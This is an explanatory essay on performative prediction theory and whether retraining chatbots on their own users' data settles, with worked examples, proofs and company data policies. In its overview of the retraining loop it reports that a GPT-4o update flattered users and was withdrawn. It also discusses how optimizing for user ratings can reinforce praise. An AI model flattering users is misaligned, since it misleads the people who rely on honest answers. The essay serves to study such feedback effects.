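# Do the stability results of performative prediction apply to retrained language models?

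## How a chatbot's own use becomes its training data

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory about models whose use changes the data their makers later train on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its framework. In one of its first examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts instead make the predicted outcome less likely, because drivers crowd onto whichever road the forecast shows as clear.

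Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that made the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true, because if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast equals the outcome it causes. Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to models that their makers keep retraining. They proved that retraining converges to such a fixed point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the training loss is well behaved.

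After a company releases a chatbot, some of what people type and click while using it goes into training its successor. Whether the theorem covers this process depends on exactly which of this data is used.

### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest public account of how a chatbot's use feeds into one round of retraining. It is a post-mortem on an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew within days because the update made the model flatter users. The description below follows that account and adds some details from other companies.

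The company releases a model. People hold conversations with it, and a few of them rate its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The company stores the conversations and ratings and filters them before training, for instance by removing the link to the user's account and masking sensitive details. OpenAI starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting candidate must pass automated tests, safety checks and trial conversations with staff. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. If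 the results are good, the company releases the candidate and the process repeats.

Users affect the loop here through the A/B test as well as through the training data. Before the GPT-4o update went out, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. So ratings can change the sequence of released models by affecting which candidates a company launches, even if no rating enters a training set.

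### Three routes into training

The slowest route is through the open web. People paste a chatbot's answers into articles, code and forum posts, and a later web crawl collects them as pretraining data, the bulk text from which a base model learns. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists publicly available internet information first among its sources of training data. Text from one company's chatbot can also end up in a rival's pretraining data. Privacy settings don't prevent this, because a user who has switched off training can still publish the chatbot's answers.

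Fine-tuning on logs is more direct. The company trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, taken here from conversations with the earlier model. How much the old model influences the new one depends on what the company does to the logs first. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. In a chat corrected this way, the prompt still comes from a user of the old model, but the new model imitates the reviewer's answer. A company that trained on raw logs would teach the new model to write like the old one.

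On the remaining route, the company uses ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people will like an answer, and then trains the chatbot to score well with it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the answer and whether it received a heart. They overrepresented answers with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set. They then trained the reward model on this set to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart.

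Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with a weight of 0.1 than with a weight of 0, and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3. This is good evidence that ratings of past models can change what the next model does, and that users notice. But the theory of retraining is about repeated rounds, and this experiment covers only one round. Han and colleagues did not collect hearts from the 0.3 version, refit the reward model and train again.

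### What the companies say they use

OpenAI may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Google does not use future chats to improve its AI models once a user turns off the "Keep activity" setting, unless the user sends feedback. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of its chatbot Claude until 8 October 2025 to accept new terms, and after that date they had to choose whether to allow training before they could continue using Claude. All three companies also offer a temporary or incognito chat that is excluded from ordinary model training. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's consumer setting does not apply to its commercial services.

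The companies treat rated conversations differently from others. If a user who has opted out of training at OpenAI gives a response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. In the same situation, Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists feedback separately from the general setting. When a user gives feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

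The data that reach training therefore overrepresent consumers relative to businesses, and people who rate responses relative to those who don't. The hearts at Meta clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. How much this matters depends on what share of a new model's training data comes from its predecessors' users, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't state in these policies.

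### Direct effect and user effect

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot overnight with one that writes shorter answers, and its users don't change. The next day's logs will still be different, because they contain the new model's answers. This is the direct effect of the model on its data. The user effect occurs when people start asking for different things, or judging answers by a different standard, because of the models they have been using. For example, someone who has spent a year with a chatbot that praises every draft may come to find a plain correction rude and rate it down.

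Bank loans have no real counterpart to the direct effect. A credit model changes what applicants do and what the bank charges them, but it does not write the applicants' files. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two channels in the bank example. A high interest rate makes default more likely, and customers rearrange their finances to get a better prediction. Both channels depend on a person's circumstances or choices, whereas a large part of the feedback from chatbots needs no human reaction.

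Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model the two effects with separate equations. In each round, a model produces several candidates and a user picks one. Candidates that fit the user's current tastes are more likely to be picked. The next model trains on the picks, with or without some fixed reference data. This is the direct effect, since the picks can only come from what the previous model produced. A second equation moves the user's tastes part of the way towards the new model's average output. Most earlier work on such loops held tastes fixed.

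All three routes can carry both effects, in different proportions. Web text and raw logs contain many of the model's own sentences, so the direct effect is large there. If reviewers rewrite the answers, most of the direct effect disappears, but the change in what people ask remains. Ratings mix the two effects and make them hard to separate, because a rise in thumbs up may come from a change in the answers or in the people judging them.

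### The four definitions

A model's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that arises once model θ is deployed. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ fits a single data point z, and E denotes the average over the data.

Repeated retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

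θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it gives rise to, so that retraining returns the same model:

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself give rise to:

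θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The last two formulas differ only in what stands inside D. For stability, all candidate models are evaluated on the same data, while for optimality each is evaluated on the data that its own release would produce. Stability is therefore much easier to check. A company can collect data under the current model, fit the best model to them and see whether it beats the one in use. To check optimality, it would have to know how people would respond to models it has never released. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model, even though a better model may exist.

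Writing the data distribution as D(θ) assumes that it depends only on the current model, so releasing the same model twice, years apart, must produce the same distribution both times. This assumption fits the direct effect fairly well, because a model's answers to a given prompt depend on the model, but it fits badly with habits that users picked up from earlier models.

### A coin that depends on its forecast

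Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect on the coin. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2.

Someone who ignores the feedback sets θ = μ = 0.2 and, for X = +1, forecasts a 70% chance of heads. But releasing that forecast moves the true chance to 74%. Squared error is smallest when the forecast equals the true chance, so each round of retraining corrects for the shift by replacing θ with μ + εθ, which here is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248. These values converge to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap. The model with θ = 0.25 is stable because releasing its 75%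 forecast makes the true chance 75%.

The optimal model is at a different point, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. It minimizes the expected loss of a model on its own data, which is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = +1 | True chance once released | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

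The optimal model overstates the coin's chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. It still has the lowest loss, because overstating the chance makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In a chatbot, steering would mean making users more predictable, which is an odd thing to want, so "optimal" is only a technical term here.

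### The question, and the answers on offer

Retraining the coin model works because the coin responds only weakly to the model's predictions and squared error is a very well-behaved loss. The question is whether anything similar holds when the model is a chatbot and several million people respond to it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences its data, provided that some part of the data does not depend on the model and that training limits the model's scale. A less hopeful view is that the stability guarantee does not apply to language models at all, because their training violates its assumptions, which ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* describes as too strict for many practical problems. Others would treat training on ratings as a separate case, because a chatbot trained to score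 well on a reward model is not being fitted to its data in the theorem's sense. Wei and colleagues are concerned about where retraining settles, since a model trained only on outputs its users picked can permanently favor whatever had an early lead. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, propose a weaker goal than a single stable model: a set of models, served at random, such that no single model would fit their pooled data better.

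## When repeated retraining is proved to settle

Retraining settled in the coin example because each round removed four-fifths of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally (Theorem 3.5) that, under three conditions, each round removes at least a fixed share of the distance to a single stable model. Two of the conditions concern the loss, and the third limits how far the data can move when the model changes.

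### The conditions and the theorem

The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the model's parameters. Plotted against the parameters, it must form a single bowl that curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola ½γθ². In symbols, for every data point z and all models θ and φ,

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ) + ∇ℓ(z; φ)·(θ − φ) + ½γ‖θ − φ‖².

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and ‖θ − φ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two models' parameters. The first two terms on the right describe the flat surface that touches the bowl at φ, and the bowl rises above that surface by at least the last term. Such a loss has only one minimum, and at distance r from it the slope is at least γr.

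The loss must also be β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in either the parameters or the data point. This rules out losses with kinks, where the gradient jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version of the proof that needs only the bound for changes in the data point.

Finally, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive:

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖.

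W is the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are piles of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If a new credit model leads every applicant to cut their debt by 3 units, the distribution moves by 3, and if only a tenth of them do, it moves by 0.3. The sensitivity condition therefore allows a large change in a few people or a small change in many, as long as a small change to the model causes only a small total shift in the distribution.

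The theorem says that if ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, although the distance shrinks exponentially. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so εβ/γ is 0.2, which matches the one-fifth of the distance that each round left. Measuring the parameters in different units can't make the condition hold. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that rescaling changes ε, β and γ individually but leaves εβ/γ the same.

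How many rounds this takes depends heavily on how close εβ/γ is to 1. If it is 0.5, seven rounds are enough to cut the error a hundredfold. At 0.9 it takes about 45 rounds, and at 0.99 about 460. Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, so 45 rounds could easily take more than a year.

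### The proof

G(θ) is the model produced by deploying a model θ and retraining on the resulting data. The proof shows that, for any two models θ and φ, G(θ) and G(φ) are closer together than θ and φ.

G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so its average gradient on those data is zero. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the allowed range, a slightly different version of this step works.) The distributions of φ's and θ's data are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data. The average gradient of G(φ) on θ's data is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖ from zero.

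On θ's data, though, the bottom of the bowl is at G(θ). Strong convexity says that the slope at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance from there to G(θ). The previous step showed that the same slope is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖, so

γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This bound falls with the curvature, measured by γ, and rises with the shift in the data, measured by ε. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings the models closer together.

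By the Banach fixed-point theorem, if a rule brings every pair of points closer together by at least a constant factor, it leaves exactly one point unchanged, and applying the rule repeatedly from any starting point converges to that point. A model that retraining leaves unchanged is, by definition, stable. Setting φ to the stable model in the inequality gives the rate of convergence.

The proof uses only averages over the data, which makes the conditions on the loss slightly easier to meet. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, give the example of the loss ½(θ − y)² − xθ², where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This loss isn't convex when x is +1, but the xθ² terms cancel on average and leave an ordinary squared error. Lee and Zrnic also generalize the theorem to data that come partly from a source no model affects. If that source supplies a share α of the data,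 the bound on the distance is multiplied by (1 − α)εβ/γ each round, so when half the data come from that source, the theorem allows twice the sensitivity.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. In one, a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if θ is lower. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. The outcome is then 1, so retraining changes the prediction back to 1. This cycle repeats forever, and no stable model exists. The loss is well behaved, but no finite ε bounds how strongly the data respond to the prediction, because an arbitrarily small step across ½ changes the outcome by 1.

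A doctor who treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off causes a jump in outcomes at the cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite studies that found such jumps in medicine, education and online search, and conclude that the sensitivity condition does not hold in many practical applications.

In the next counterexample, retraining fails however weakly the data respond. The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but has no curvature. If θ starts above 0, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining gives θ = 1. The models keep alternating between −1 and 1, even if ε is one in a million. Zero is a stable model, but retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

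A lack of curvature mostly slows training in ordinary machine learning, but it can prevent repeated retraining from converging at all, because a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other. Kinks in the loss can also prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues construct a strongly convex loss with a kink for which retraining alternates between two distant models, again for any positive ε.

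These examples show that the guarantee fails if any one of the conditions is dropped. A loop that violates a condition can still settle, as some do in the simulation below. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, a bounded parameter range, a continuous and convex loss, and any finite ε are enough to ensure that at least one stable model exists, though retraining may never reach it.

### The loop multiplier and its sign

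The remaining condition, that ε stay below γ/β, is easiest to understand in a model with one number. Suppose the deployed model predicts θ and the average outcome is then a + mθ. Under squared loss the best prediction is the average outcome, so retraining follows the rule

θ(next) = a + mθ.

The constant a is the model-independent signal, the part of the data that would be the same whichever model was deployed. The response coefficient b is the share of the deployed prediction that reappears in the next data. Each retraining multiplies any deviation from the stable point by the loop multiplier m. In this simple case m equals b, because the retrained model predicts exactly the average outcome.

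The stable point is a/(1 − m), and after t rounds the distance from it is mᵗ times what it was at the start. With a = 1 and a first model at θ = 0, the multiplier produces four kinds of behaviour:

| m | Stable point | θ in rounds 0 to 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | Approaches from one side |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | Swings from side to side and settles |
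| −1.2 | 0.45 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | Oscillation that grows |
| 1.2 | −5 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | Runaway |

A stable point exists in all four rows, but retraining reaches it only when m is between −1 and 1. Hardt proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a more general version of the rule, in which the model makes a different prediction for each input. At m = 1 there is no stable point, and the prediction rises by 1 every round. At m = −1 the prediction alternates between 0 and 1. In the runaway case, a model that starts below the stable point, such as at −6, keeps falling instead of rising.

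The theorem's ratio εβ/γ limits the size of m but not its sign. Sensitivity is a distance, so it is the same whether the data move towards the model's prediction or away from it, and the theorem gives the same result for multipliers of 0.5 and −0.5. The sign matters when a loop fails to settle, because the models oscillate if m is negative and keep moving in one direction if it is positive.

Traffic forecasts can create negative feedback, because drivers who see a longer forecast delay react in ways that shorten the actual one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues model a forecast of how long a trip will take. Suppose that rain would add 10 minutes if nobody saw the forecast, and that drivers' reactions reduce the actual delay by half of the forecast delay. A forecast of 10 extra minutes then leads to a delay of 5. The retrained forecast of 5 leads to a delay of 7.5, and further retraining brings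 the forecasts closer to about 6.7, alternating above and below it. Video recommendations create positive feedback, because a platform shows a video more prominently if it expects people to watch it. A chatbot would also create positive feedback if its praise taught users to expect more praise.

The sign also determines which remedies work. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that (εβ/γ)ᵗ is the best general convergence rate for retraining on the latest data alone. It also shows that, in a related framework that measures changes in the data differently, retraining on an equal mixture of data from the last two rounds guarantees convergence up to a ratio of about 1.155 instead of 1.

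In the one-line model, such a mixture helps far more with oscillation than with runaway. At m = −1.2, mixing the last two rounds equally makes the swings shrink instead of grow, because data from the high and low rounds partly cancel. At m = 1.2, the model still runs away, but by about 13% a round in the long run instead of 20%. No weighted average of past rounds can stop it, because they all lie on the same side of the stable point.

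### Gradient steps instead of full retraining

Theorem 3.5 assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody does for a large model. Perdomo and colleagues also analyzed repeated gradient descent, which deploys a model, measures the average gradient on the resulting data and takes one step downhill before deploying again:

θ(next) = θ − η × the average gradient of the loss on D(θ).

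The step size η controls how far the parameters move. They proved that this also converges at a linear rate, but under a stricter condition. Even with very small steps, their proof requires ε to be below γ/(β + γ). When β equals γ, as with squared error in the one-line model, ε must be below ½ instead of 1. They left open whether the stricter condition is necessary or results from their method of proof.

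Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it came from the proof. With a suitable step size, repeated gradient descent converges for every ε below γ/β, provided that the stable model isn't at the edge of the allowed range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the gradient is biased because the current data differ from the data at the stable point, but the bias is at most εβ times the current model's distance from the stable model. The gradient on the stable model's data is at least γ times that distance. If εβ is smaller than γ, the bias can't turn the step more than 90 degrees away from the right direction, so small enough steps bring the model closer to the stable one.

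Above the threshold, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues constructed a case where gradient descent fails for every step size. In other cases it can still converge, as the one-line model again shows. With the loss ½(y − θ)², a gradient step changes the multiplier from m to 1 − η(1 − m). For m = −1.2 and a step size of ½, the new multiplier is −0.1, so a loop that oscillates ever more widely under full retraining settles within a few rounds. For m = 1.2, the new multiplier is 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every step size, so smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it.

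### Limited data

So far every round has used the whole distribution D(θ), but a company sees only a sample of it. Perdomo and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for samples. If ε is below γ/(2β), half the earlier limit, and the company collects enough data in each round, then with high probability the retrained model comes within a chosen distance δ of the stable model and stays there.

The amount of data required grows like (1/(εδ))ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of a data point, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly over the rounds. Halving δ multiplies the requirement by 2ᵈ. For a loan applicant with ten features and one outcome, that is a factor of 2,048. With a hundred dimensions, the factor has 31 digits. The requirement grows this fast because the proof needs the sample to be close to the full distribution in earth mover's distance, and in many dimensions a sample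 leaves most of the space empty.

Training doesn't need that much resemblance, since it uses the data only through the gradient. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that a model can converge even if it is redeployed after each update on a single data point. Their proof assumes the usual conditions, a limit on how noisy the gradients are, and ε below γ/β. The average squared distance to the stable model then falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, and the number of dimensions no longer appears as an exponent. The exponential requirement is therefore a weakness of the original proof, and high-dimensional data do not in themselves prevent settling.

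Noise matters more when the multiplier m, the factor by which exact retraining shrinks distances, is close to 1. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several models retrained side by side, shows that if each round misses the exact retrained model by at most e, the lasting error is at most e/(1 − m). This limit is 2e when m is 0.5 and 10e when m is 0.9. One remedy is to average the models from later rounds, which *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyzes for m below 1. The averaging has to start after an initial period of retraining, or the average retains too much of the first model.

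### How far the stable model is from the optimal one

A model can be stable without being optimal, as the coin showed. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between the two:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This holds for every stable model and every optimal one, even if there are several. It requires strong convexity but not that ε be below γ/β, so it applies to any stable model that exists, whether or not retraining would find it.

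In the coin example, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is about 0.08, so the bound is correct but loose. It is useful mainly when the model has little influence, because it grows with ε and soon allows the two models to be at opposite ends of the range. Even a stable model near the optimum, where the loss is nearly as low as it could be, can be bad in ways that the loss doesn't measure.

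Retraining until the model settles is still attractive, because looking for the optimum directly can be much harder. Perdomo and colleagues showed that even when the conditions of Theorem 3.5 hold, the loss of each model on its own data, plotted against θ, can form a hill instead of a bowl. Descending from the top then leads to different places depending on the direction of the first step.

### A simulated bank

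Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated bank. They took the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. On these they trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. Three of the ten features could change in response to the model: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. Each simulated person lowered these features by ε times the weights the model gave them, which reduced their predicted risk but not their actual chance of default. A larger ε meant that the features were easier to change.

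The researchers added a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex, with γ about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 was that small. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, the models oscillated at a large ε, as expected when people move their features against the weights the bank chooses.

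The simulation suggests that the conditions are much stricter than necessary. Repeated gradient descent converged for small values of ε, even though none of the values tested met its original condition. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran the simulator at ε = 100, about ten thousand times the threshold. Their method still approached the stable model when it processed many people's data between deployments. Khorsandi and colleagues used the same dataset with a different rule for how applicants respond, and found that training on the last two rounds instead of one nearly halved the early changes in loss that deployments caused.

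One likely reason for the slack is that the theorem assumes two worst cases occur together: the loss has its least curvature and the data move as much as they could. The evidence is limited because the applicants were simulated and followed a smooth rule, without the jumps that break the sensitivity condition. Still, it shows that a loop can settle even if it fails the theorem's test, as a loop with a language model may well do.

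## The case that retraining settles even when the model's influence is strong

In the bank simulation, retraining could settle even when applicants responded far more strongly than the theorem allows. Hardt suggests this might happen more generally because retraining can find the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. His main example is a video platform that predicts watch time. Promoting videos with high predictions raises their actual watch time, but watch time also depends on the quality of the video, which the predictions don't change.

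### The update rule

Hardt assumes that when a company deploys a model f, the average outcome for an input x (here, a video) is

α f*(x) + b f(x).

The function f* is the signal that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality. α is the strength of that signal, and b is the response coefficient. This is the one-number model from the previous section, applied to each input separately.

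The company retrains by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty δf(x)² on large predictions. Apart from a constant, the cost of predicting p for a given input is (p − average outcome)² + δp². It is lowest where (1 + δ)p equals the average outcome, so

fₜ₊₁(x) = (α f*(x) + b fₜ(x)) / (1 + δ).

The only model this rule leaves unchanged is α f*(x)/(1 + δ − b). Each retraining multiplies the difference from that fixed point by b/(1 + δ), the loop multiplier. Retraining therefore settles from any starting point if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

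The model may also change how often each input appears, by any amount, as long as no input disappears. Hardt can allow this because he finds the best prediction for each input separately, and that prediction doesn't depend on how common the input is. The sensitivity condition in the older theorem limits these shifts too.

Suppose α is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal. Without a penalty, the fixed point is f*, and the error falls to a tenth of its initial size after 22 rounds. The table shows the predictions for two videos with qualities of 10 and 4, starting from a model that ranks them in the wrong order. Each cell gives the prediction for the better video, then for the worse one.

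| Setting | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 22 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.9, δ = 0 | 0, 10 | 1, 9.4 | 6.5, 6.1 | 9.0, 4.6 | 10, 4 |
| b = 1.2, δ = 0 | 0, 10 | 1, 12.4 | 26, 72 | 271, 660 | −5, −2 (never reached) |
| b = 1.2, δ = 0.5 | 0, 10 | 0.7, 8.3 | 3.0, 2.3 | 3.3, 1.4 | 3.3, 1.3 |

In the first row, the better video overtakes the worse one in round 10. In the second, the multiplier is 1.2 and both predictions grow without limit. The worse video stays ahead forever because each round magnifies the first model's mistake along with everything else. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the multiplier to 0.8. The error then falls to a tenth of its initial size after 11 rounds, and the better video takes the lead in round 9.

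Practitioners normally add such a penalty to keep a model from fitting the quirks of its sample. Here it limits how much of the model's influence carries over from one round to the next. For positive b, any δ above b − 1 is enough for retraining to settle, and δ = 2b keeps the multiplier below one half. This agrees with the older theorem. A squared penalty on the parameters raises the curvature γ without making the gradient more sensitive to the data, so it lowers εβ/γ. Hardt's main addition is to identify where the loop settles.

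### Why only the ranking survives

The fixed point is the signal multiplied by α/(1 + δ − b). In the third row of the table this factor is one third, so the model predicts 3.3 and 1.3 for videos whose qualities are 10 and 4. The order and ratio are correct, but the absolute numbers are wrong. Hardt describes this as recovering the direction of the signal without its size. That is enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but not for a bank that needs to know an applicant's actual chance of default.

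A company that knew b could undo the scaling, and Hardt shows how to estimate b from successive releases. But undoing it can reverse the ranking. At b = 1.2, the performatively stable model for the unpenalized loss predicts −5 for the better video and −2 for the worse one, so it ranks the worse video first. The penalized model isn't performatively stable for the unpenalized loss, but it ranks the videos correctly.

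Even the ranking is preserved only if b is about the same for every input. Hardt also works out the case where b varies, in which each input gets its own scaling factor. Suppose the better video has b = 0.2 and the worse one, which people watch mainly because the platform promotes it, has b = 0.9. With α = 0.1 and no penalty, the predictions settle at 1.25 and 4, in the wrong order. A penalty of 1 changes them to about 0.56 and 0.36, which restores the right order. So a penalty larger than stability requires can still be useful, because it makes the differences in b matter less.

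### Normalization instead of a penalty

If only the ranking matters, the company can rescale the model to an overall size of 1 after each retraining, before deploying it. Hardt calls this normalization. Each round then adds the same push of strength α towards the signal, and the model's influence can't outgrow that push because every deployed model is the same size.

He measures progress by the angle φ between the model and the signal, treating both as arrows of length 1. For any positive α and non-negative b, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(α + b), which is always below 1. Convergence fails only if the first model points exactly opposite the signal. With α = 0.1 and b = 1.2, a tenfold reduction in tan(φ/2) takes at most 29 rounds. With b = 10, it takes up to 232. Choosing a sufficient δ requires an estimate of b, but normalization doesn't. However, normalization can be very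 slow when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal. The theorem doesn't cover negative feedback, such as that from traffic forecasts.

### Language models trained on their own text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to a language model retrained on a mixture of real text and its own output. Given the text so far, called the context, such a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when these probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. Suppose that a share λ of the data comes from the current model Pₜ and the rest from a fixed distribution of real text P*. Perfect retraining then gives

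Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ,

so each round multiplies the gap between the model and real text by λ.

Here 1 − λ takes the place of α, and λ takes the place of b. Because the two add to 1, the multiplier can't exceed 1 and no penalty is necessary. The fixed point is also P* itself instead of a rescaled version. Suppose real text continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time, but the first model gives it 50%. If 5% of the data are fresh, one retraining raises this to 52%. After 45 rounds it reaches 86%, which reduces the gap from 40 percentage points to 4.

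The fresh share can shrink over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, which approaches zero. If the share halves every round instead (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the shares add up to only 1, and about 29% of the gap never closes.

Companies often add to their old data instead of replacing them, which makes the correction much slower. The current model already matches the whole pool, so adding more of its own text doesn't change it. Fresh text does, but by less each round because each batch is a smaller part of the growing pool. If the company adds the same amounts every round, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−f), where f is the fresh share of the added text. The table compares the two policies.

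| Fresh share of new data | Rounds for a tenfold cut, latest data only | Each tenfold cut, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 100 times as many rounds |
| 10% | 22 | 10¹⁰ times as many |
| 5% | 45 | 10²⁰ times as many |
| 1% | 230 | 10¹⁰⁰ times as many |

At a fresh share of 5%, a model trained on everything would in practice never correct an early mistake. The same inertia can help if the pool began as human text, because the gap then starts at zero and, under perfect fitting, stays there however much of the model's output the company adds.

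### The earlier debate over model collapse

Researchers had already argued for several years about model collapse, in which generative models degrade as they train on the output of earlier ones. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that a bell curve refitted only to its own samples narrows until it shrinks to a point. With ten samples a round, its expected standard deviation falls by about 2.7% each time. They also proved that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and a large enough share of the original real data stays in the training set. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought wide attention to the problem with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which found that training on model output alone leads to collapse.

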